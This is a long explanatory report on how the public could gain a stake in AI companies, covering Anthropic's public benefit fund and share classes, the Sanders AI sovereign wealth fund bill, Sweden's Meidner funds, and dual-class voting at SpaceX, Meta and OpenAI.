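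If the shares rose to ten times the offer price, they would pass five targets. By then, the board could have added up to 10 percent of the company to the original 5 percent, ignoring dilution from new shares issued to others. The public's portion would grow with the company's success, as it would under a windfall clause, but the increases would begin at a far lower level of wealth. However, a windfall clause would oblige the company to pay, whereas Anthropic's board can decline every increase.

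The board also decides how the fund spends its money until it approves separate rules for governing the fund. After that, control will pass to named managers. 日本時事新聞 lists the first four as chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, co-founder Jack Clark and Neil Buddy Shah. Shah chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and Zinner notes that the trust's existing trustees choose new trustees. The workers and other groups that the fund might help do not choose any of these people.

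Anthropic made the fund a limited liability company that it wholly owns, rather than a charity, to allow more kinds of giving, but this form gives outsiders less protection. American charities must use their assets for charitable purposes, and state attorneys general can take them to court if they don't. This power let California and Delaware demand conditions from OpenAI. Unless Anthropic's forthcoming rules prevent it, its directors could change the fund's purpose. Anthropic has said that it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but the public has no evident way to enforce that commitment either.

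Anthropic says that about 20 percent of its shares will go to the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The figure combines the new public benefit fund, a programme that matches employees' donations, and the founders' pledges to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The fund and the matching programme have already received shares. The founders' pledges are voluntary, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the founders can withdraw them.

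### Money without votes

Seger and colleagues distinguish sharing AI's profits from sharing decisions about how companies develop and use it. They place the windfall clause under profits, and Anthropic's fund also belongs there, judging by the five questions. OpenAI's offer could fit either category.

| | Windfall clause | OpenAI's profit cap | OpenAI's 5% offer | Anthropic's fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
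| Does the stake pay? | Only if annual profit passes 0.1% of world output | Only after investors reached their caps | Citizens would share the returns | When the board or managers make payments |
| Does it carry votes that can change an outcome? | No | No, though the nonprofit controlled the company by other means | Undecided as of July 2026 | No |
| Can the beneficiaries direct those votes? | There are none | The public could not direct the nonprofit | Undecided as of July 2026 | There are none |
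| Can anyone cancel, dilute or sell the stake? | The company could shift its profits or refuse to pay | OpenAI removed the cap in 2025 | Depends on the law creating the fund | The fund can sell its shares, and new issues can dilute them |
| Who would enforce it? | Courts, if a party to the contract sued | State attorneys general, in part | Depends on the law creating the fund | No outside body so far |

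A donor could improve some of these answers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its non-voting shares generally become ordinary voting shares when transferred to an unaffiliated party. If the fund gave its shares to an independent, publicly elected body, that body would have votes, and Anthropic's directors could no longer redirect the money.

But companies have a reason to give away money before they give away control. A gift of 5 percent of the shares costs the other owners about a twentieth of their claim on future profits, while a veto could cost them far more, as it did the firm in the bargaining example. The public is more likely to get a veto while a company still needs something in return, such as land and electricity for data centres, government contracts or permission to release a new model.

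## Obtaining a stake by law

A legislature can require companies to hand over shares. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed moving half of every large AI company into a public fund almost at once. Sweden's trade unions adopted a slower plan in 1976, under which union-run funds would have taken control of most large Swedish companies over several decades.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. AI here covers data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the tax would apply to Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

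Companies would pay in newly issued shares, and the Treasury would have to end up with 50 percent of the total. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would therefore issue 100 new ones, because issuing 50 would give the Treasury only a third. If Larch, the robotics company with 1,000 shares, were big enough to qualify, it would issue another 1,000. The founder's stake would fall from 60 percent to 30, and the residents' from 40 percent to 20.

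The Treasury would receive half of each share class, so founders could not keep control through a class with extra votes. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund the same number, which would protect the fund from dilution.

A seven-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to elect as many directors as possible. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government equal representation on each board, but the bill sets no number of seats. If Larch's founder and all 400 residents voted against the fund, the vote would be tied, and the existing directors would normally stay in office under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. In a company with millions of shareholders, many never vote. If four-fifths of the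 private shares voted, all against the fund, the fund would win by 50 votes to 40 and could usually fill the whole board.

The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and the company's solvency. They could do so at shareholders' expense, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Sanders told reporters that commissioners could work to stop decisions that would cause widespread job loss, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). This power is close to the veto in the bargaining example, but citizens could influence its use only through elections.

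AI companies that also have other businesses would first have to split. An AI company could not run, own or lend to a non-AI business, share directors with one, or belong to one. Amazon, for instance, would have to separate its AI data centres from its retail business. This would prevent a parent company from draining profits out of a half-public subsidiary, but it could be very hard to carry out. Axios compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998, shortly before companies came to depend on both together.

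Existing companies would have 90 days from the bill's enactment to complete the split and pay the tax. Companies that qualified later would have 90 days from that point. A company that underpaid would face an extra charge at a 60 percent rate.

### Where the yearly payment would come from

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

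The bill doesn't guarantee anyone that money. It authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, less expenses, but Congress would still have to pass a law releasing it. Congress could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of direct payments.

The fund would also need cash, which Sanders expects to come from company dividends, though he acknowledged to reporters that many AI companies are not yet profitable. To pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion, because private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same amount per share. Large American companies typically pay a little over 1 percent of their value in dividends each year. At 1 percent, the fund would collect $70 billion, or about $206 per person. The fund's directors could vote for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less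 to invest.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose work the bill draws on, suggest in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund could also borrow against its shares or sell some. They think a stake this large would leave room for regular sales without weakening the fund's influence. But if the fund sold 5 percent of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent within a decade. Sanders's plan rules out such sales, and the bill bars payouts that would require them.

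Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would bear half of any loss. If share prices halved, the 5 percent payment would drop to about $515.

### Is it a tax or a seizure?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation. Before Sanders released the bill's text, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argued that his plan would do this. According to the article, shares are property, and taking them would still require compensation if the transfer were called a tax, since Congress could otherwise take half of someone's house and call that a tax. The article emphasizes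 control, because deciding how to use property is a large part of owning it and Sanders openly wants the government to decide.

If the courts agreed, the government would owe shareholders roughly $7 trillion, about as much as it spends in a year on everything.

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law article behind the bill, Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the power to tax is a power to take property without paying for it. They add that existing shareholders would keep all their shares, though each would be worth less. They also cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision as precedent for taxes paid in goods. It allowed Maryland to make oyster packers pay a tax in empty shells, which the state used to rebuild its oyster beds.

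The precedent is of limited help because an oyster shell gave Maryland no say in how the packers ran their businesses. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also identify a harder test to pass, since courts have tended to see a demand for money, or something interchangeable with it, as a tax and a demand for a specific asset as a taking. Investors often treat listed shares as nearly equivalent to cash, but no court has settled whether they pass this test. Unlisted shares would be less likely to pass, and a stake large enough to control the company is harder still to describe as a substitute for cash. Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not design the tax with a controlling stake in mind.

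A second constitutional rule requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. A state with a tenth of the country's people would have to supply a tenth of the revenue, which is unworkable for a tax on companies clustered in a few places. The bill tries to avoid the rule by calling the charge an excise, which is a tax on an activity, here "systemically important AI activity". But Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that its economic effect would probably resemble a property tax's, and courts have treated some property taxes as direct. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law if it passes.

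People also dispute whether the public has earned a share. Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from books, songs, code and conversations that millions of people created, mostly without asking or paying them. The Volokh Conspiracy answers that nearly every product rests on earlier people's knowledge, so the same reasoning could justify seizing almost anything, and that writers whose work a company copied illegally should sue for damages. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, reports a related objection from Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who says that Norway and Alaska filled their funds with revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

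### The effect on investment

A tax on shares that already exist cannot discourage the investment that created them. The bill would also tax future shares, which could do the most damage.

Suppose a company is worth $100 million, half owned by the fund and half by private shareholders. It sells new shares to build a $10 million data centre. The new investors need shares worth $10 million, and the fund gets the same number free. If the data centre adds exactly its cost to the company's value, the company is now worth $110 million. The fund owns $55 million of that and the new investors own $10 million. The original private shareholders' stake falls from $50 million to $45 million. They break even only if the data centre is worth $20 million, twice what it cost.

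If the company borrowed the money or used its own profits, the fund would bear half the cost and receive half the gain, so the data centre would only have to be worth what it cost. The bill would therefore push companies towards debt and reinvested profits. That is manageable for Microsoft but much harder for a young company that has no profits and depends on selling shares.

A company just below $200 million in revenue might also choose not to grow, because its owners would lose half the company at that threshold. It could not avoid this by splitting in two, because the bill adds together the revenue of companies under common control.

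Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment and that public directors might delay some development, but they think AI's current and growing harms are worse than these drawbacks. The American Action Forum also worries about competition, because government directors with identical instructions would sit on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but it would be hard to tell coordination from several boards following the same mandate.

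Axios points out that ordinary savers would also pay part of the tax, because pension funds and retirement accounts own AI companies. The Congressional Research Service calculates that eight large technology companies make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500, an index of big American firms. A worker with $50,000 in a fund that tracks the index therefore has over $20,000 in those eight. If AI accounted for half of their value, the tax would cost her about $5,000, or nearly five years of the promised payments. Most Americans own far less stock than that, so the payments, if made, would exceed their losses sooner.

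### Companies that leave

Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. American companies usually move their legal home abroad by having a foreign company buy them. Under the bill, the merged company would still count as American under the tax code if the American company's former shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers mostly worked in the United States and at least a quarter of its employees, payroll, assets or income remained there.

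The bill makes an exception for a company with substantial business in its new country, as defined by rules in force in January 2017. Those rules required about a quarter of the group's staff, pay, assets and income to be there. A company could therefore escape by moving about a quarter of its operations, but not by changing its address alone. The bill also does little about founders who start their next company in London or Singapore.

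### The bill's prospects

*An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) describes public co-ownership of AI as an idea with bipartisan support, but that support has not extended to this bill. The Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and by mid-August BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed a single sponsor and no further action. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and a senator would then have to reintroduce it.

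### Sweden's plan for a gradual takeover

Sweden is the main historical case of an attempt to shift control of companies through compulsory share issues. Its blue-collar union confederation, LO, negotiated wages for much of the country at once and tried to secure equal pay for equal work. A welder earned about the same at a struggling firm as at a thriving one. This forced weak firms to improve or close. But workers at the most profitable firms therefore asked for less than their employers could have paid, and the shareholders kept the difference.

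LO asked Rudolf Meidner, an economist who had helped design the wage policy, to find a remedy. He published a proposal with Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond in 1975, and LO's congress adopted a version of it the next year. Every year, larger companies would issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits to funds run by the unions. The companies would keep the cash and could still invest it, but existing shareholders' stakes would shrink. The funds would not sell their shares. Individual workers would receive no shares or dividends, and the funds would spend their income on more shares and on things like training.

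Meidner wanted power for workers as well as a fairer division of wealth. Swedish employees had recently gained seats on company boards, but he thought their influence would remain limited as long as others owned the companies.

The speed of the takeover depended on profits. Suppose a company's annual profit equals 10 percent of its value. It issues shares worth a fifth of that, so the number of shares grows by 2 percent a year. The old shareholders keep the same number of shares, and after *t* years they own 1/1.02^*t* of the company. The fund owns the rest:

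fund's share = 1 − 1.02^(−*t*)

The fund reaches half when 1.02^*t* equals 2, which takes ln 2 / ln 1.02, or about 35 years.

| Annual profit as a share of company value | New shares each year | Fund's share after 10 years | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8% | 8% | 87 |
| 10% | 2% | 18% | 35 |
| 20% | 4% | 32% | 18 |

The first row is closest to a company whose shares trade at 25 times its annual profit, as those of popular technology companies often do. Under Meidner's formula, an AI developer that was still losing money would issue no shares, because the number issued depends on profit.

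### What happened to the Swedish funds

The Social Democrats, LO's political allies, lost the election of September 1976 after 44 years of almost unbroken government. Opponents had campaigned against the funds, but nuclear power was also a major issue, and the party's vote fell by only about one percentage point. Its leaders had never been as keen on the plan as LO was, and they revised it repeatedly over the next several years, weakening it each time.

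Business owners had accepted high taxes and strong unions for decades, but they treated the funds as a threat to private ownership itself. Employers' organisations paid for a long publicity campaign, and polls found many more opponents than supporters. The Social Democrats still won the 1982 election with the funds in their programme, so people who disliked the funds did not necessarily vote on that basis. On October 4, 1983, at least 75,000 people marched against the funds in Stockholm. During the parliamentary debate that December, a photographer caught Kjell-Olof Feldt, the finance minister defending the funds, writing a rude verse about them. Parliament passed the law the same month.

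By then, little remained of Meidner's mechanism. Companies paid a 20 percent tax on profits above an allowance, and a small payroll charge, instead of issuing shares to the funds. Five regional funds used the money to buy shares on the stock market. Each fund could hold no more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company, which limited the five together to 40 percent. Local unions could ask to cast half of a fund's votes in their own company. The funds had to earn a return for the state pension system. The law ended new payments into them after 1990.

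The funds never came near their voting limits across Swedish industry and ended up owning only a few percent of the stock market. A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election and abolished them. It put much of their money into research foundations and venture capital companies. The Social Democrats returned to power in 1994 and did not bring the funds back.

It is unclear how much the funds discouraged investment. Swedish share prices rose strongly in the 1980s, which suggests that investors were not very afraid of the weak version of the funds. IKEA's founder moved the company's ownership to a Dutch foundation in 1982, and the family behind the packaging company Tetra Pak left for Britain at about the same time, but Sweden's wealth and inheritance taxes gave them other reasons to do so.

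### A single transfer or a gradual one

Speed is the clearest advantage of a single transfer. Under the Sanders bill, the public could own half of the large AI companies within months. A Meidner plan that began in 2027 would take until about 2062 to acquire half of a company with a 10 percent profit rate, and would have to survive some seventeen congressional elections. Sweden's funds lasted about eight years, and even Meidner's original formula would have given them only 15 percent of such a company in that time. If AI replaced most labour in the meantime, workers would lose the power to strike in defence of the scheme before it gave them a majority of the shareholder votes.

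Issuing shares gradually discourages investment less than issuing them all at once. Under Meidner's formula, a project that earned 10 percent a year would leave its private investors with about 8 percent, because their stake would shrink by 2 percent annually. Under the Sanders bill, if new investors required 8 percent, a project financed by new shares would have to earn 16 percent to leave the original shareholders no worse off. Congress could narrow this gap by taxing only existing shares, but the fund's percentage stake would then shrink as companies issued more. Investors would also have to believe that a government that had taken half of an industry would not do so again.

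In Sweden, making the transfer gradual didn't reduce owners' resistance, even though they would lose little in any one year. They could work out how much the formula would eventually take, and they fought the much weaker law of 1983 partly because they expected later governments to strengthen it. The slow timetable mainly gave them more elections in which to defeat the transfer. A single transfer would provoke even fiercer opposition before it passed, because shareholders would stand to lose $7 trillion at once and could spend a great deal on stopping it. A smaller single transfer, like the one Bearer-Friend and Polcz had in mind, would give them less reason to fight.

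After a transfer, the scheme needs public support to survive. The Swedish funds paid nothing to individuals, so few people suffered a visible loss when the government dissolved them. An annual payment of $1,000 would give Americans a reason to oppose repeal. But it would not give them a reason to defend the fund's voting rights, which Congress could give up while continuing the payments.

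## How AI companies separate votes from shares

The Sanders bill would take half of every share class because founders can otherwise sell most of a company and keep most of the votes. Musk at SpaceX and Zuckerberg at Meta hold shares with ten votes each. Anthropic gives its founders a single share that outvotes all the others on most questions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let a separate body choose most or all of the directors. (A company whose shares all have equal votes can also escape its owners' control if they are too scattered to act together.)

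### Anthropic's five classes

Anthropic filed its S-1, the document American companies must publish before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. An amendment on November 2 still gave no price or number of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Told Bankers IPO Pricing Figures Were Inaccurate, Reuters Reports* (2026). Another on November 10 offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Investors ultimately bought 1.127 billion shares at $83, and trading began on the Nasdaq on November 19, according to Anthropic. The final prospectus kept the founders' voting majority and the separate right to choose most of the board.

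Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls this structure "novel". It has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, other investors and the founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
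| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Limited matters only |

The general vote decides most matters that Anthropic puts to its shareholders, including who fills the other three board seats. Class A holders can never outvote the founders' Class F share, even together. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that buyers generally can't affect the result "regardless of how they vote". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the founders' share will still carry 50.1 percent of the vote if the company sells another billion Class A shares. The remaining 49.9 percent would be split among more shares.

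The founders' votes therefore have little to do with how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they each hold about 240 million Class A shares, which makes about 1.7 billion in total. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) gives a total of 13.1 billion shares of all classes before the company enlarged the offering, so the founders own roughly an eighth of Anthropic. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98 percent of those shares and keep a say over the controlling vote.

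Class N separates money from votes even more than Class A does. Its holders can vote only where the law requires it. Delaware law, for example, generally gives a class a vote on a charter amendment that would damage its own rights. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, both in Class N, according to Zinner. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N alongside the public offering.

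The members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which votes Anthropic's Class T share, are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic filed, the trust had four members, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and national security specialist Richard Fontaine, and one empty seat. Members serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They don't manage the company or set its strategy, so if they wanted it to delay a model, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

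Class E is the least conspicuous class, but it may matter in a crisis. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the trust can restrain the founders only while enough employees support it or stay out of the dispute. Public shareholders have no comparable way to overrule either group.

### When the founders disagree or leave

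The founders' company decides by majority how to vote its Class F share, so any four of the seven founders can control the vote (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority forms, for example because one founder abstains and the others divide three to three, the share's votes split the same way as the Class A votes.

If the founders deadlock and a proposal wins 60 percent of the Class A votes, it also gets 60 percent of the Class F votes and passes with 60 percent of the total. Class A holders therefore decide the general vote, and a holder with a fifth of that class goes from about 10 percent of the vote to 20. The founders can prevent this whenever four of them agree, so outsiders gain influence mainly when the founders are divided.

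A founder can lose their place by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The Class F share starts to lapse when two or fewer members remain, and Lichtenberg adds that this must last for 90 days. But founders can name successors in a confidential, ranked list, Dina reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026). Successors count towards the number remaining, according to the Reuters report. The share could therefore outlast the founders whose judgment Anthropic cites as the reason for creating it, and shareholders would not know in advance who might inherit the founders' votes.

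If the share lapsed, Class A holders would control the general vote and could elect three directors. The trust would still elect the other four, because Class T has no expiry date. Ordinary shareholders would gain influence, but they could not take over the board.

### SpaceX, Meta and OpenAI

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. SpaceX listed its shares in 2026 with a more familiar structure than Anthropic's. Each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten. Musk held about 42 percent of the equity and 79 to 82 percent of the votes, according to figures from around the time of the listing.

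If all of Musk's shares are Class B, those percentages imply that Class A holders own a little more than half of SpaceX but have about a tenth of the votes. Out of every 100 shares in the company, Musk owns 42, which carry 420 votes. If that is about 80 percent of the total, all 100 shares carry about 525 votes, which requires roughly 47 Class B shares and 53 Class A shares.

Meta, which owns Facebook and develops its own AI models, also gives Class B shares ten votes each. In early 2025 Mark Zuckerberg held about 14 percent of the company's shares and 61 percent of its votes, enough to defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supported. Unlike Anthropic's founders, Zuckerberg doesn't need anyone's agreement to use his majority, and Meta has no equivalent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

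The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI. It owns 26 percent of the company, and Microsoft held about 27 percent after the recapitalisation. If each share had one vote, neither could fill the board alone. But the Foundation has separate rights to appoint and remove directors, so its power over the board doesn't depend on the size of its stake. It could still replace the directors if OpenAI issued enough new shares to cut that stake to 10 percent.

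The Foundation's board chooses its own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board after the recapitalisation, which makes the Foundation a weaker check on the company, since those directors would have to find fault with their own decisions. Unlike Anthropic's trust, though, the Foundation answers to state attorneys general.

### What a public stake would command

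Suppose a public fund bought a fifth of Anthropic's Class A shares. There are at most about 8.5 billion of these shares, excluding the Class N shares held by Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own public benefit fund, so a fifth could cost up to about $140 billion at the offer price. Class A shares carry 49.9 percent of the general vote, so the public fund would have just under 10 percent, and it would have no vote for the four directors chosen by the trust. The founders could outvote it whenever four of them agreed.

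The same money spent on Class N would buy the same claim on profits but no votes, so the public could not elect any directors even if it owned all of Class N. But Class N generally converts to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A fund would therefore get voting shares if it bought Amazon's stake, but not if it accepted newly issued Class N from Anthropic.

A fifth of SpaceX's Class A shares would be more than a tenth of the company but carry only about 2 percent of the votes. At Meta, using the early 2025 figures, a fifth of the Class A shares would be about 17 percent of the company and carry about 8 percent of the votes.

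The voting power the public gained from a compulsory transfer of half the company would depend on which class of shares the law required. The simplest law would require each company to double its number of shares and give all the new ones to the fund as Class A. At SpaceX, the fund would receive 100 votes for every 100 existing shares, which carry 525 votes on average. The public would then own half of SpaceX but cast 16 percent of the votes. Musk's equity would fall from 42 percent to 21 percent, but he would still have about two-thirds of the votes.

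The Sanders bill avoids this by taking half of each class:

| Public stake | Anthropic's general vote | SpaceX | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of Class A | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Half the company, all in new Class A shares | About 30% | 16% | 31% |
| Half of every class | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Meta is the only one of the three companies where issuing new Class A shares would be enough to end control by one person or the founders. Zuckerberg's voting power would fall to about 42 percent, so the fund could outvote him if most other shareholders sided with it.

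Even with half of every class of Anthropic's shares, the fund might not control the board. If the bill's rule applied to single-share classes, the fund would get a second Class F share and a second Class T share. It would have 50 percent of the general vote and would probably win the three seats filled by that vote, because some private shareholders never vote. But it would tie with the trust over the other four seats. If neither conceded, the existing directors would normally stay. The public would own half the company but choose three of seven directors, unless the law also changed how the trust's seats were filled or the trust agreed to share them.

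A legislature that owned half of OpenAI's ordinary shares could not elect any directors with them, and owning half of whichever shares carry the Foundation's special rights would produce another tied vote. To control these companies, it would have to acquire shares and also rewrite the rights attached to Anthropic's Class T share and to the Foundation's stake in OpenAI.

Shareholders without enough votes to change a company's decisions can sometimes sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, shareholders can sue directors who fail to do this if they own 2 percent of a listed company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. A public fund could easily meet that threshold, but a worker who lost her job to Claude could not sue on this ground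 unless she joined enough shareholders to reach it. Winning would be difficult, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, and it doesn't specify how much weight they must give workers' interests.

The same legal devices could instead give the public more power. A charter could give a publicly elected body a share like Class T, which would let it choose most of a company's directors without receiving any profits. The cost to other shareholders would come entirely from those directors' decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given this kind of power to a body that the public doesn't elect.

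### Protecting a mission from investors

Anthropic limits shareholders' power because safety can be expensive. Suppose a new model would earn $10 billion if the company released it now, but the directors want to spend six months testing it. In an ordinary company, investors who disliked the delay could vote to replace the directors, or sell to a buyer who would. The directors might release the model early to keep their jobs. Under Anthropic's structure, investors can lower the share price by selling, but they can't remove the directors.

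Anthropic points to decisions that cost it revenue. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was especially good at finding ways into computer systems, and it chose not to build image and video generators. These decisions show that its leaders have sometimes accepted lower revenue for reasons that an impatient investor might reject. But Anthropic made them before it had public shareholders, so they can't be used to judge how much protection it needs from those shareholders.

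The structure protects the founders' and trustees' goals, which may not include caution. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its business depends on using AI to improve AI. He also thinks the trust looks like a good corporate board, but not one built around AI safety. If he is right, freedom from shareholders lets the company be careful but gives it little reason to be more careful than its rivals.

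Another defence of founder control is based on financial returns. Lichtenberg reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor who tracks American stock-market listings. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. Investors have evidently been willing to accept fewer votes, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025 had several classes.

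This doesn't establish that founder control causes high returns. Founders with the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on keeping the votes, and those companies might have done as well under ordinary voting rules. Three years is also a short time to judge a structure that may last decades. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 against giving founders extra votes permanently, mainly because a founder who is the best person to run a company when it lists may no longer be so twenty years later.

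### Objections from shareholders

Large pension funds have opposed unequal voting rights for years. They often hold shares in almost every big company because they track an index, so they can't easily sell a company's shares when they dislike how it is run, and voting is their main way to influence it. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, an American association whose members include many public pension funds, asked the main US stock exchanges to require companies to end unequal voting within seven years of listing, unless shareholders of each class agreed to extend it. The exchanges still allow unequal voting to continue indefinitely, and Anthropic's structure has no end date.

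The pension funds have not been able to hold out for better terms. In 2017 S&P Dow Jones, which runs the S&P 500, stopped admitting companies with multiple share classes, but it reversed the policy in 2023. Excluding popular technology companies had made the index less representative of the market, and founders had kept listing with unequal votes anyway.

Because Meta's founder holds a majority of the votes, investors who wanted more attention to safety could not force the company to change. Reuters reports that activist shareholders had tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings and that the company had resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue. Stronger voting rights might not have prevented the harm, since many investors could have sided with management.

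Whoever holds a majority of the votes can block a hedge fund that wants a dangerous model released early, but can also block a citizens' fund that wants slower job losses. Even a fund acting for every adult in the country would have to rely on persuasion. This weakens the usual argument for protecting AI companies from their shareholders, which assumes that shareholders will push for faster profits.

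If trustees or foundation directors who can override investors use that power badly, outsiders cannot easily remove them. They earn nothing extra when the company does well, so a higher share price is less likely to sway them, but they also lose little by neglecting the job. Annual public elections would make them more accountable, but could expose a safety decision to a badly informed campaign or to a political party that wanted the company's money. Longer terms between elections would reduce that risk without letting trustees choose their own successors.

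### Control without shares

The reversal of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is the clearest case of employees and an investor overcoming a board's formal control. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's directors exercised their legal right to remove him as chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, offered jobs to him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was reinstated within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

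Much like the buyer in Hart's coal mine example, the directors had legal control of a company that almost nobody would have stayed to run. If AI later did most of the engineers' work, legal control over the board would matter more, but the company would still need computing power.

Anthropic depends heavily on its suppliers. Zinner puts its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, slightly more than the company would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic estimates that it will net about $117 billion from its share sales, so it can pay for now. To meet the later commitments, it will have to grow very quickly or keep raising money.

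Some of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Google sells it computing power, owns 13.4 percent of it, and has agreed to provide up to another $10 billion if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Google also competes with it through the Gemini models. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers loans to help pay the rent on it, and bought about $1 billion of Class N shares. The contracts determine when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier has used its rights under these contracts to pressure Anthropic. But a supplier could exert pressure without openly using those rights, because Anthropic's managers know how a dispute could hurt the company.

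These companies accepted shares without votes partly because they had other ways to protect themselves. Google would still have considerable leverage with Class N shares, but citizens who received them would have none, because they would have no chips to withhold or loans to call in.

Governments can also pressure AI companies without owning any part of them. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the military and defence contractors. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court ruled on August 27 that the designation was unlawful retaliation, although litigation was reportedly continuing in October.

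The court's decision limited how far officials could go, but the dispute had already lasted months. A government can also withhold contracts, restrict exports or, under the Defense Production Act, order a company to put the government's needs first. Citizens might use elections to direct this power toward protecting jobs or civil liberties. In the Anthropic case, however, the government was trying to remove a company's limits on surveillance, so the state's leverage did not give any to the people who might be watched.

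## Why many small shareholders rarely direct a company

Shareholders in an AI company might have little say in how managers run it, even if every share carries one vote and no founder or trust has special control. This happens under dispersed ownership, when so many people hold shares that no one has enough to direct the company.

Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, made the problem famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They found that many of America's largest companies had "no dominant owners" (quoted in Cheffins and Bank). In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), Means had sorted the 200 largest companies by who controlled them. Some had an owner with all the shares, a majority, or a minority large enough to dominate. In others, someone held control through a legal device such as non-voting stock. Means classed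 the rest as controlled by their managers. In the 1932 book, manager-controlled companies made up 44 percent of the companies and held 58 percent of their combined wealth. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned about a third of one percent of its shares.

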